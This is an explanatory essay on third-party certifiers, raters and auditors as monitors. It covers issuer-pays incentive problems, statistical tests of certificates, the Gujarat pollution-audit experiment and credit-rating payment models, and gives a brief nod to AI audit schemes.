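# Third-party certifiers and ESG raters as monitors: incentive problems, designs that worked, and AI safety audits

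## What certifiers and raters do for buyers who cannot check

A third-party certifier is an organisation, separate from both buyer and seller, that inspects a product, factory or company against a written standard and issues a certificate if it passes. ESG raters score companies for investors on environmental, social and governance conduct. People use both to learn things they cannot practically check themselves, such as whether a supplier's fire exits open, how much carbon a company emits, or how carefully an AI developer tests its models. However, most certifiers and raters are businesses, and many of them charge the firms they judge.

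In the summer of 2012, a shopper at a branch of the discount chain KiK in Germany could judge the cut and price of an "Okay men" garment on the spot, and its seams after a few washes. But she could not learn from wearing it what conditions were like inside Ali Enterprises, the factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that made clothes for KiK. On 20 August 2012, the factory obtained a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard covering nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages, as Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people.

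The factory was later found to have had no fire alarms, two permanently locked second-floor exits, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine that burned quickly and blocked the stairs, according to *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that later joined a complaint against the certifier. The group's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that a Karachi court sentenced two men to death for arson in 2020. Arson does not explain why so many people could not get out.

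KiK had far more money and staff than any shopper but seems to have known little more about the factory. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK wrote that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained, and that it had placed its orders in good faith. KiK wrote this in its own defense, but retailers ordinarily rely on other people's inspections of buildings on other continents, as KiK described doing.

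### Qualities that use does not reveal

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can learn about them, a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 and restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by looking before she pays. She can judge an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after she has bought and tried it. In both cases she can penalize the seller for a false claim, by refusing to buy the dress or by not buying that brand of tuna again.

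Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the credence attribute, a quality that a buyer cannot verify even after buying and using the product. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe two branches of the later literature. One studies experts who both diagnose a need and sell the remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a garage that replaces an engine when an adjustment would have been enough. The other branch studies attributes of the production process, such as whether a farmer grew food organically. Certification of labour conditions belongs to the second branch, because a buyer cannot tell from wearing a shirt whether the factory kept its exits locked.

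Markets supply too little of such a quality when nobody verifies it. Suppose a shirt costs $5.00 to make in a dangerous factory and $5.40 in a safe one, and buyers would pay $1.00 extra for a shirt they knew came from a safe factory. Safety is then worth having, since buyers value it at more than the 40 cents it costs. But buyers cannot tell the shirts apart, so all shirts sell at one price. If half the factories are safe, buyers will pay at most $5.50 for a shirt. At that price a safe factory makes 10 cents a shirt and a dangerous one makes 50, so any owner who stops spending on safety gains 40 cents a shirt and loses no customers. As more owners do this, the safe share falls to a quarter, buyers will pay at most $5.25, and each remaining safe factory loses 15 cents a shirt. Eventually no safe factories are left, a result that no buyer wanted and no single buyer could have prevented by shopping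 more carefully.

Kerschbamer and Sutter give the matching prediction for expert sellers. If the seller is not liable for poor quality and the customer cannot verify what she received, standard theory predicts the lowest quality at the highest price, and customers who foresee this may not buy at all. Real sellers behave better than that. In a field experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with colleagues in Athens, undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in groups of three over the same routes. One passenger acted as a local, another asked in Greek whether the driver knew the way and said he was new to the city, and a third used the same script in English. Drivers took both strangers on longer detours than the local, about 5 per cent of the distance. They overcharged the English speakers on 23 per cent of rides and the Greek speakers on 6 per cent. Most English speakers therefore paid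 the correct fare for the route, even though the driver would never meet them again and kept any extra he charged.

That is a useful correction to the theory, but it offers only limited reassurance about factories. A cheating driver gained about three euros once, from a passenger sitting behind him, while a factory owner who cheats saves money on every shirt, at the expense of workers the buyer will never meet.

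In the Athens experiment, the researchers could detect the detours because each passenger carried a GPS logger, which an ordinary tourist does not. A certifier provides this kind of check for a whole market. No shopper would pay for a visit to a Karachi factory to check one shirt, but when the cost is spread over all the shirts the factory ships in a year, each buyer pays very little.

### From the standard-setter to the reader

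Several organisations usually stand between the factory and the person relying on the certificate. Readers tend to confuse them, and it matters which one did what. The SA8000 system had the following parties in 2012.

| Party | Task | At Ali Enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements | Social Accountability International (SAI), which created SA8000 in 1997 |
| Accreditation body | Approves certifiers as competent and independent | Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), an organisation related to SAI |
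| Certifier | Decides whether to issue the certificate | RINA, an Italian company |
| Auditor | Visits the site and gathers the evidence | RI&CA, a subcontractor, by Clean Clothes Campaign's account |
| Client | Opens its doors and receives the certificate | Ali Enterprises |
| Reader | Relies on the certificate | KiK and, through KiK, its customers |

The same division of labour holds well beyond clothing. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes widely used standards such as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 but leaves all certification to outside certifiers. According to ISO, accreditation is optional, and a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one. A reader who sees "ISO certified" therefore still has to find out which certifier issued the certificate and whether an accreditation body had approved that certifier.

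Accounts differ on who inspected the Ali Enterprises factory. Walsh and Greenhouse wrote of two inspectors working on behalf of Social Accountability International (SAI). RINA (2018) stated that it had carried out a two-stage audit itself. Clean Clothes Campaign maintains that RINA never visited and that RI&CA, which lacked SAAS accreditation, did the work in June and July 2012. SAAS, the accreditation body, learned of the certificate from RINA, according to SAI's *Q & A* (2012). If the campaign is right, the company that SAAS had approved never sent its own staff to the factory. SAI and SAAS announced in December 2012 that they would no longer allow subcontracting in Pakistan.

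European law now insists on part of this chain. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) names working conditions among the social characteristics about which a trader must not mislead consumers. It also prohibits sustainability labels that have neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind them. Travalyst's *ECGT Guidance Document* (2024) reproduces the four conditions that a scheme must meet:

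- it is open to all willing traders on fair terms;
- its owner consults experts and stakeholders on the requirements;
- it has procedures for non-compliance, including withdrawal of the label;
- a third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, monitors compliance.

The rules apply from 27 September 2026, according to *Empowering Consumers Directive*, a page by Ecocert, a certifier that sells such monitoring. None of the four conditions determines who pays the third party.

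### Where the money and the findings go

Under the issuer-pays model, the client pays for its own rating, certificate or audit. It picks a certifier and signs a contract. The certifier sends an auditor, receives the auditor's report and decides whether to certify. If the client passes, it shows the certificate to its buyers, who pay nothing directly and see the least, because the detailed findings normally stay with the client and the certifier. After the fire, labour organisations asked SAI, SAAS and RINA to disclose the audit reports on the factory. Six years later RINA was still declining, citing legal reasons.

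Under user-pays, the people who rely on the judgement pay for it. For example, a fund manager subscribes to an ESG rater, or a retailer orders its own factory audits. The company being assessed no longer controls the fee, but it has less reason to cooperate with scrutiny it did not ask for. The payer receives the findings and may keep them private, since competitors could otherwise use them for free. In that case, the public learns no more than it did under issuer-pays.

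The party that orders an audit may not be the one that pays for it, so both are worth asking about. KiK describes the four earlier audits of Ali Enterprises as its own but does not say who paid for them. Economic theory does not clearly favour having the users of an audit pay for it. Von Wangenheim (2019), in *Certification as Solution to the Asymmetric Information Problem?*, notes that nearly all theoretical work assumes that producers pay, and he cites a result by Stahl and Strausz (2017) in favour of that arrangement. Buyers can partly see a producer's decision to seek certification and learn something from it before any auditor arrives.

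### Certificates, ratings and audit reports

A certificate records a pass against a standard. The SA8000 certificate that TÜV Italia (2020) issued to an Italian bus operator, for example, lists the company's sites, the services covered, the lead auditor's name and validity dates about three years apart. Anyone can understand a pass, but a factory that barely passed holds the same certificate as a model employer. The certificate may also be based on a visit made years earlier.

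A rating is a score, which lets an investor rank companies that would all pass a certification. To produce one score, the rater has to weigh unlike things against each other. If emissions and labour conditions count equally, a company with 80 points for emissions and 40 for labour gets the same 60 as a company with 60 for each. A fund manager who cares mainly about workers would prefer the second company, but she can't tell the two apart from the overall score.

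An audit report sets out what the auditor examined and found. Of the three documents, it is the most useful for making a decision and the one outsiders see least often. Even a full report can mislead a reader who misjudges its scope, because a remark outside the scope looks the same on the page as a finding within it. In June 2012 an affiliate of the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, a factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. The audit was commissioned by a member of a corporate scheme for supplier audits. The building collapsed less than a year later and killed 1,138 people. OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, records the allegation that the audit report described the quality of construction as good. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* statement replies that the building's structure lay outside the scope of a social audit. In ECCHR's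 *More for show than safety*, the human-rights lawyers who brought the complaint accept that assessing the structure may not have been the auditors' task, but reasonably ask why the report then praised the construction at all.

### The same problem one level up

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work properly, which the reader cannot check either. An auditor who tries every exit door and one who ticks a box from the manager's office can produce identical certificates. The careful audit costs more, so, as with the shirts, careless certifiers have lower costs and lose nothing if readers cannot distinguish them from diligent ones. A certifier's diligence is itself a credence attribute. Von Wangenheim argues more generally that certifiers themselves sell an experience or credence good and face the same temptations to hide or falsify information as the producers they certify. Yet *Certification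 Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods* (Sheldon 2017) found that agricultural economists had concentrated almost entirely on how labels and certificates solve the original problem, and had neglected whether the experts behind them act in good faith.

Buyers can judge tuna by eating it, but they learn little about a safety certificate from years of relying on it. Most factories with locked exits never have a fire, so a worthless certificate can go unnoticed for years. Even a disaster may not show whether the audit was sound. RINA maintains that Ali Enterprises complied with SA8000 when it was audited and that conditions had changed substantially by the time of the fire, about two months later. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, survivors recalled that they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or face dismissal. So the auditors may have been careless, the factory may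 have deceived them, or it may have locked its doors after they left. The audit report might help an outsider choose between these explanations, but it remains confidential. According to the OECD's summary of the complaint against RINA, mediation failed when the company refused to sign the settlement. In December 2020 the Italian government's contact point for such complaints recommended a humanitarian gesture to the families, without any implication of liability.

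Accreditation is the usual remedy, but it adds another organisation whose diligence buyers cannot observe. Some economists expect a certifier's concern for its reputation to keep it honest anyway, but four incentive problems make that less likely.

The issuer-pays conflict arises because the client chooses and pays the certifier, and can hire a different one the next year. A certifier therefore risks losing income if it fails a client, but may face no consequences if it passes one that should have failed.

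In ratings shopping, a client seeks several judgements, or threatens to, and uses only the most favourable. The published rating can make the client look better than it is even if every rater is honest, because readers do not see the ratings the client discarded.

In lenient-standards competition, certifiers or standard-setters win clients by being easier to satisfy. This can happen without anyone lying. A factory that would fail a strict standard applies under a loose one, and readers who do not know the difference treat the two labels alike.

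Capture occurs when an intermediary comes to serve the client's interest through bribes, personal ties, dependence or hopes of future work. A single auditor can be captured even if their employer wants strict inspections, and capture can persist even when someone other than the client pays.

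## How to test whether a certificate carries information

The certificate itself does not show these incentive problems, so a buyer has to look for them in the certifier's record. The buyer should ask how often the certifier passes firms that do not comply.

Suppose that 50 of 100 firms comply with a standard, and that a certifier passes 95 per cent of the firms that comply and 85 per cent of those that do not. On average, it certifies 47.5 compliant firms and 42.5 non-compliant ones, so a certified firm has about a 53 per cent chance of complying (47.5 in 90). Without the certificate, the buyer would have put the chance at 50 per cent. If the certifier passes only 20 per cent of the non-compliant firms, the chance that a certified firm complies rises to about 83 per cent (47.5 in 57.5).

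The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. With T for "the firm complies" and S for "the firm holds the certificate", it reads:

P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not T) × P(not T)]

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, shows that a certificate should raise a buyer's estimate of how likely a firm is to comply only if complying firms hold it more often than non-complying firms do. This is equivalent to certified firms complying more often than uncertified ones, which is usually easier to check.

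A high compliance rate among certified firms proves little by itself. If 90 of the 100 firms already comply, the lenient certifier can truthfully advertise that 91 per cent of the firms it certifies comply. Its refusals are more informative than its passes, but firms do not show refusals on their labels. In the original example, it refuses 2.5 complying firms and 7.5 others, so a refused firm has only a 25 per cent chance of complying.

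The example also assumes that every firm applies. Suppose instead that only 10 per cent of complying firms apply for the certificate, against 40 per cent of the others, perhaps because firms with something to hide gain more from being certified. The strict certifier now sees 5 good applicants and 20 bad ones, and passes 4.75 of the good and 4 of the bad. Although it has judged the applicants well, a certified firm has only a 54 per cent chance of complying, barely better than a firm picked at random. This is adverse selection into certification, where the firms that least deserve a certificate are the most likely to apply for one.

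### Repeating the inspection

The most direct test is for someone else to repeat a sample of the certifier's work. The US government does this with hospitals. To bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, a hospital must pass a survey by either a state agency or an approved private body. The private route is called accreditation, with the private body as the certifier and the hospital as its client. PSQH's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* describes how state inspectors survey some accredited hospitals again within 60 days.

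The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, defines a "rate of disparity" between the two surveys. In its example, state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious breaches at 60. The private body had found comparable problems at 22 of the 60, so it missed 38, and 38 out of 200 is a disparity of 19 per cent. This figure understates how often the certifier misses serious breaches, because the 200 include 140 facilities that had none to miss. The certifier missed 63 per cent of the 60 bad facilities, which is much closer to the number needed for Bayes' rule.

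NCHR, a health research group, cites official disparity rates of 46 per cent for hospitals and 57 per cent for psychiatric hospitals. By the regulation's definition, this means the private bodies missed serious problems at nearly half of the hospitals that inspectors checked. However, conditions can change in 60 days, and PSQH notes that CMS, the Medicare agency, assumes the problems were already there at the first visit. The second inspector can also be wrong. A second opinion checks the first only if both parties measure the same thing, which ESG raters often do not.

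### Readings just inside the limit

If a standard sets a numerical limit, a buyer or regulator can check the reported readings for signs of falsification. Emissions from several hundred factories should spread fairly smoothly across a legal limit. If auditors report 200 factories just below it and 20 just above, somebody has probably altered the readings, as auditors did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

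This test is cheap because it needs no new visits. But factories may buy just enough filtering to get under the limit, so accurate readings could bunch there too. Having someone else measure some of the factories again would distinguish this from false reporting, because accurate readings would stay just under the limit. A smooth spread is also weak evidence of honest auditing, since an auditor who invents readings well below the limit leaves no pile at its edge. The test cannot be used for a yes-or-no requirement such as an unlocked fire exit.

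### Refusals, suspensions and withdrawals

A certifier that almost never refuses applicants is probably passing firms that fall short. If 20 of 100 applicants fall short and the certifier refuses 2, it passes at least 18 of the 20. The exception is a certifier that makes applicants fix their problems before it passes them, so a buyer should also ask what changed between the first visit and the certificate.

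Refusal rates are hard to compare across certifiers. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) lists 21 denials in 1,186 hospital surveys in the 2021 fiscal year. The Joint Commission, which dominates the market, denied 4 hospitals in 913 surveys. DNV, a smaller rival, denied 13 in 167, which makes it look about 18 times as strict. But a quarter of DNV's surveys were initial surveys, against 4 per cent of the Joint Commission's, and a private certifier must deny a hospital when an initial survey finds a serious breach. If every denial came from an initial survey, the denial rates for those surveys would be 31 per cent at DNV and 11 per cent at the Joint Commission. DNV would then look about three times as strict, based on only 17 denials across the two certifiers.

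CMS also warns of a "false low" in denials, because private bodies sometimes recorded serious deficiencies as lesser ones. Hospitals voluntarily withdrew 69 times that year, more than three times the number of denials. Some may have withdrawn before they could be denied, so it helps to ask for the number of withdrawals as well as denials.

TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, revoked only two certifications in its first ten years, according to Edelman. From January 2003 on, it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none of them required any member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that complaints had led it to terminate one member publicly. The 12 per cent refusal rate does little to show that TRUSTe was strict, because even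 the lenient certifier in the worked example refuses 10 per cent.

### Websites with a privacy seal

The remaining test is whether certified firms later behave better than uncertified ones. Edelman ran it on about half a million of the most visited websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. He disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered, then scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

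By these measures, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5 per cent). A user who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe's members tended to run elaborate sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads and controlled for traffic and type of site, the association shrank by about half but remained statistically significant. The gap also depends on which members one counts. Of the 1,554 members on TRUSTe's full list in January 2006, 3.4 per cent were untrustworthy, so "more than twice as likely" may overstate the problem for the membership as a whole.

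TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad members Edelman had named was on its list by mistake. The first objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a site could send. Maxmoolah.com, a site offering "free" gifts, could therefore hold a seal while a single sign-up brought 485 emails a week. The study shows that the seal did not mean what an ordinary user would probably take it to mean. That matters more to anyone relying on the seal than whether TRUSTe misapplied its own standard, which the study does not establish.

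A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287 (1 per cent). With so few bad sites, the difference could easily be due to chance. Edelman reports that industry sources attributed the better result to BBBOnLine's more detailed evaluation of applicants. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaints record, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones.

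TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 61 sites that held the seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy, although Edelman judged them by their later conduct because he had no record of their conduct at the time. He suggests that the good early members gave the seal a reputation, which worse sites could then profit from while users were slow to notice the change. Firms' repeated renewals of the seal show only that it brought in customers.

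TRUSTe later paid $200,000 to settle a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015).

### Accredited hospitals

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals accredited by private bodies with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. The study used 2014 Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. It measured deaths within 30 days of admission, readmissions within 30 days of discharge, and patients' ratings from a national survey.

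| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | Difference for accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.1 to 0.8 points lower |
| Deaths, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.3 lower to 0.3 higher |
| Readmissions, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.4 to 1.3 points lower |
| Readmissions, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 1.2 lower to 1.6 higher |
| Patient rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 stars lower |

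Lam and colleagues tested four clinical outcomes, so they set a stricter threshold for significance than usual (a p-value below 0.0125). The gap in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which missed that threshold. They concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is a little strong, since the data are also compatible with a small benefit.

Dr Pellegrini, giving his own views in the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), objects that the accredited and state-reviewed hospitals are too different to compare. Ninety-three per cent of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and none was a major teaching hospital. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status, region and patients' other illnesses, but billing records do not show how sick a patient was on arrival.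 If large accredited hospitals take the sickest patients, the comparison understates their quality. But they may also have more money to spend on care, which would make accreditation look better than it is. These data do not show which bias is larger.

Pellegrini also writes that the gap in medical deaths, applied to more than 3 million patients, amounts to 12,000 fewer deaths in hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. The arithmetic is right, but the confidence interval runs from about 3,000 to 24,000, and accreditation prevented that many deaths only if it caused the whole gap.

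The study shows that a patient learns little from knowing which kind of body inspected a hospital. It cannot show whether inspection works, because both groups of hospitals had been inspected. The choice of private body also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by DNV and the Joint Commission on 24 outcomes and finds a significant difference on one, about what chance alone would produce. DNV has a higher refusal rate, but patients at the hospitals it accredits do not clearly get better care.

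### Whether the certificate changed anything

A buyer choosing between two suppliers may not care why the certified one is safer. Even if certification only attracts firms that were already careful, it still helps her find them. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether it changes firms' conduct, which can't be determined from the raw difference in safety between certified and uncertified firms.

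Simply comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can be misleading, as studies of the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 show. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified Spanish firms with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, though neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was almost 13 times as high, probably because firms in dangerous industries have more reason to seek certification.

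In the United States, by contrast, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that the same standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and that injuries fell further after certification. So a buyer cannot assume that a standard that attracts good firms in one country will do so in another.

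Certification can also widen the gap without any firm improving. If 25 of the 50 good firms in the first example get certified and no bad firm does, the share of good firms among the uncertified falls from a half to a third. *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* (Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that this drop can drive the remaining good producers out of the uncertified market, leaving society worse off when certification is costly or inaccurate.

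Records from before certification help an evaluator judge its effect. In *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, hospitals that gained accreditation had an average mortality rate of 10.5 afterwards, against 8.0 in hospitals that never gained it. This gap does not show that accreditation did harm, because the first group's rate had been 12.0 beforehand. Mortality might also have fallen without accreditation, so an evaluator has to compare the change in accredited hospitals with the change over the same years in similar hospitals without accreditation. The evaluation found no improvement in quality.

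Another way to avoid selection is to compare each client with itself. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) followed 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a surprise visit by the Joint Commission to three weeks after. Patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, and mortality then returned to its earlier level. The inspectors probably saw better care than patients normally received.

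## Who should hire and pay the auditor

Hiring and paying an auditor involves three decisions: who supplies the money, who selects the auditor, and whether the auditor's fee or future work depends on what it reports. The usual proposal for fixing uninformative audits, to stop clients from paying for their own, treats these as one decision. A factory could pay a fixed charge to a regulator that assigns auditors at random, so that it could not pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. If a retailer paid for the audit but let the factory choose the firm, the factory would probably choose the one most likely to pass it.

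The best evidence on these choices comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed all three at once.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's water and smoke, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

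Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about $480 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

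With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits, and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
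- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93 per cent of control plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of the plants at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. So the cluster of reported readings just under the limit did not come from plants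 filtering just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings at control plants were within the limit, and auditors falsely reported a further 29 per cent as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, a rough calculation using Bayes' rule puts the chance that a reading they called compliant was within the limit at about 66 per cent under the old system and about 92 per cent under the new one.

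Some false reporting continued. At treated plants, auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just inside the limit, while 14 per cent of back-check readings fell in that range.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms, so a regulator that receives bad audits may not need to replace the auditors.

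### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, surveyors took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 per cent reduction for air and water pollutants combined, so its figure does not show that difference. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the most extreme values reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings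 were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned of closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over.

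Better audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them. According to a Harvard teaching case (Pande 2016), manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court kept the audits but ordered the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

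The researchers also tried inspecting plants more often. A companion report, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how recently retired board staff raised the number of government inspections at a random half of plants from about two a year to four. These plants received more citations and more threats of closure, but their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant. The report suggests that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. This analysis was preliminary, and the estimated effects of better audits and more inspections are too close to show that better audits are more effective.

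### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every treated plant got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

We have some weaker evidence on two of them, accuracy pay and back-checks. Over the first year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. This suggests accuracy pay made auditors more honest, unless something else changed at treated plants at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after they learned from a back-check there that their reports could be checked.

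Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a regulator only raised the fee, an auditor could keep the increase or hand some of it back to the plant, since nobody would be checking the readings. If it only added back-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business from plants that chose their own auditors. If it assigned auditors at random but left the fee at $480, honest auditors would lose money on every visit. Anyone who copies only one part should not expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

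The results also cover only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might start bribing the back-checkers. Yearly random assignment would work badly for some jobs, such as financial auditing, where the auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for these.

### What Gujarat kept

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which published the companion report and helped pay for the study. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors to plants at random since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

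Research money paid for the central fund, but under the permanent scheme the plants once again pay for the audits, at a fixed rate. J-PAL does not say whether the permanent scheme includes an accuracy bonus or whether false readings have stayed rare.

| System | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | What the fee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits before the reform | The plant | The plant | Whatever the two agree, possibly including the result |
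| Experiment, 2009–2010 | A central fund | A random draw | Nothing in year one, accuracy in year two |
| Scheme since 2015 | The plant | A random draw | Nothing; the rate is fixed |

Gujarat therefore made plants pay for their audits again, but did not let them choose the auditor or set the fee. This seems sensible, because a plant that pays the same fee whoever audits it and whatever they find has little influence over the auditor, unless it can withhold payment after a bad report. But the experiment tested payment from a central fund, so its results do not strictly apply to this arrangement. An AI audit scheme that copied Gujarat's funding model would face the same uncertainty.

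India has since adopted random selection nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, require registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random, as the legal information site TaxTMI explains. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

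### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment, because the same agencies have worked under both models. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody published the first ones in 1909 in a volume he sold to readers. No law required anyone to use them, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that they moved bond yields and narrowed the gap between what different investors knew. So ratings that users pay for can be informative and support a business.

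User-pays, however, has a free-rider problem because information is easy to pass on. Suppose it costs $10,000 to rate a bond and 100 investors would each pay up to $150 to see the rating. Together they value it at $15,000, so the rating is worth producing. But if half of them get it from a friend, the agency can collect at most $7,500 and will do less work or none. Financial History (2015) reports that investors who had not bought the agencies' books got the ratings from others.

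Free-riding may help explain why, in the 1970s, the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and public bodies that sell bonds. Another proposed explanation is the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened the bond market and made issuers more eager to prove they were financially sound. But it should also have made investors more willing to pay for ratings, and historians have not settled on a cause.

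Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For four years, issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other, often for ratings of the same bond. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the agencies' ratings before and after S&P switched. It finds that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid both agencies.

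Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern.

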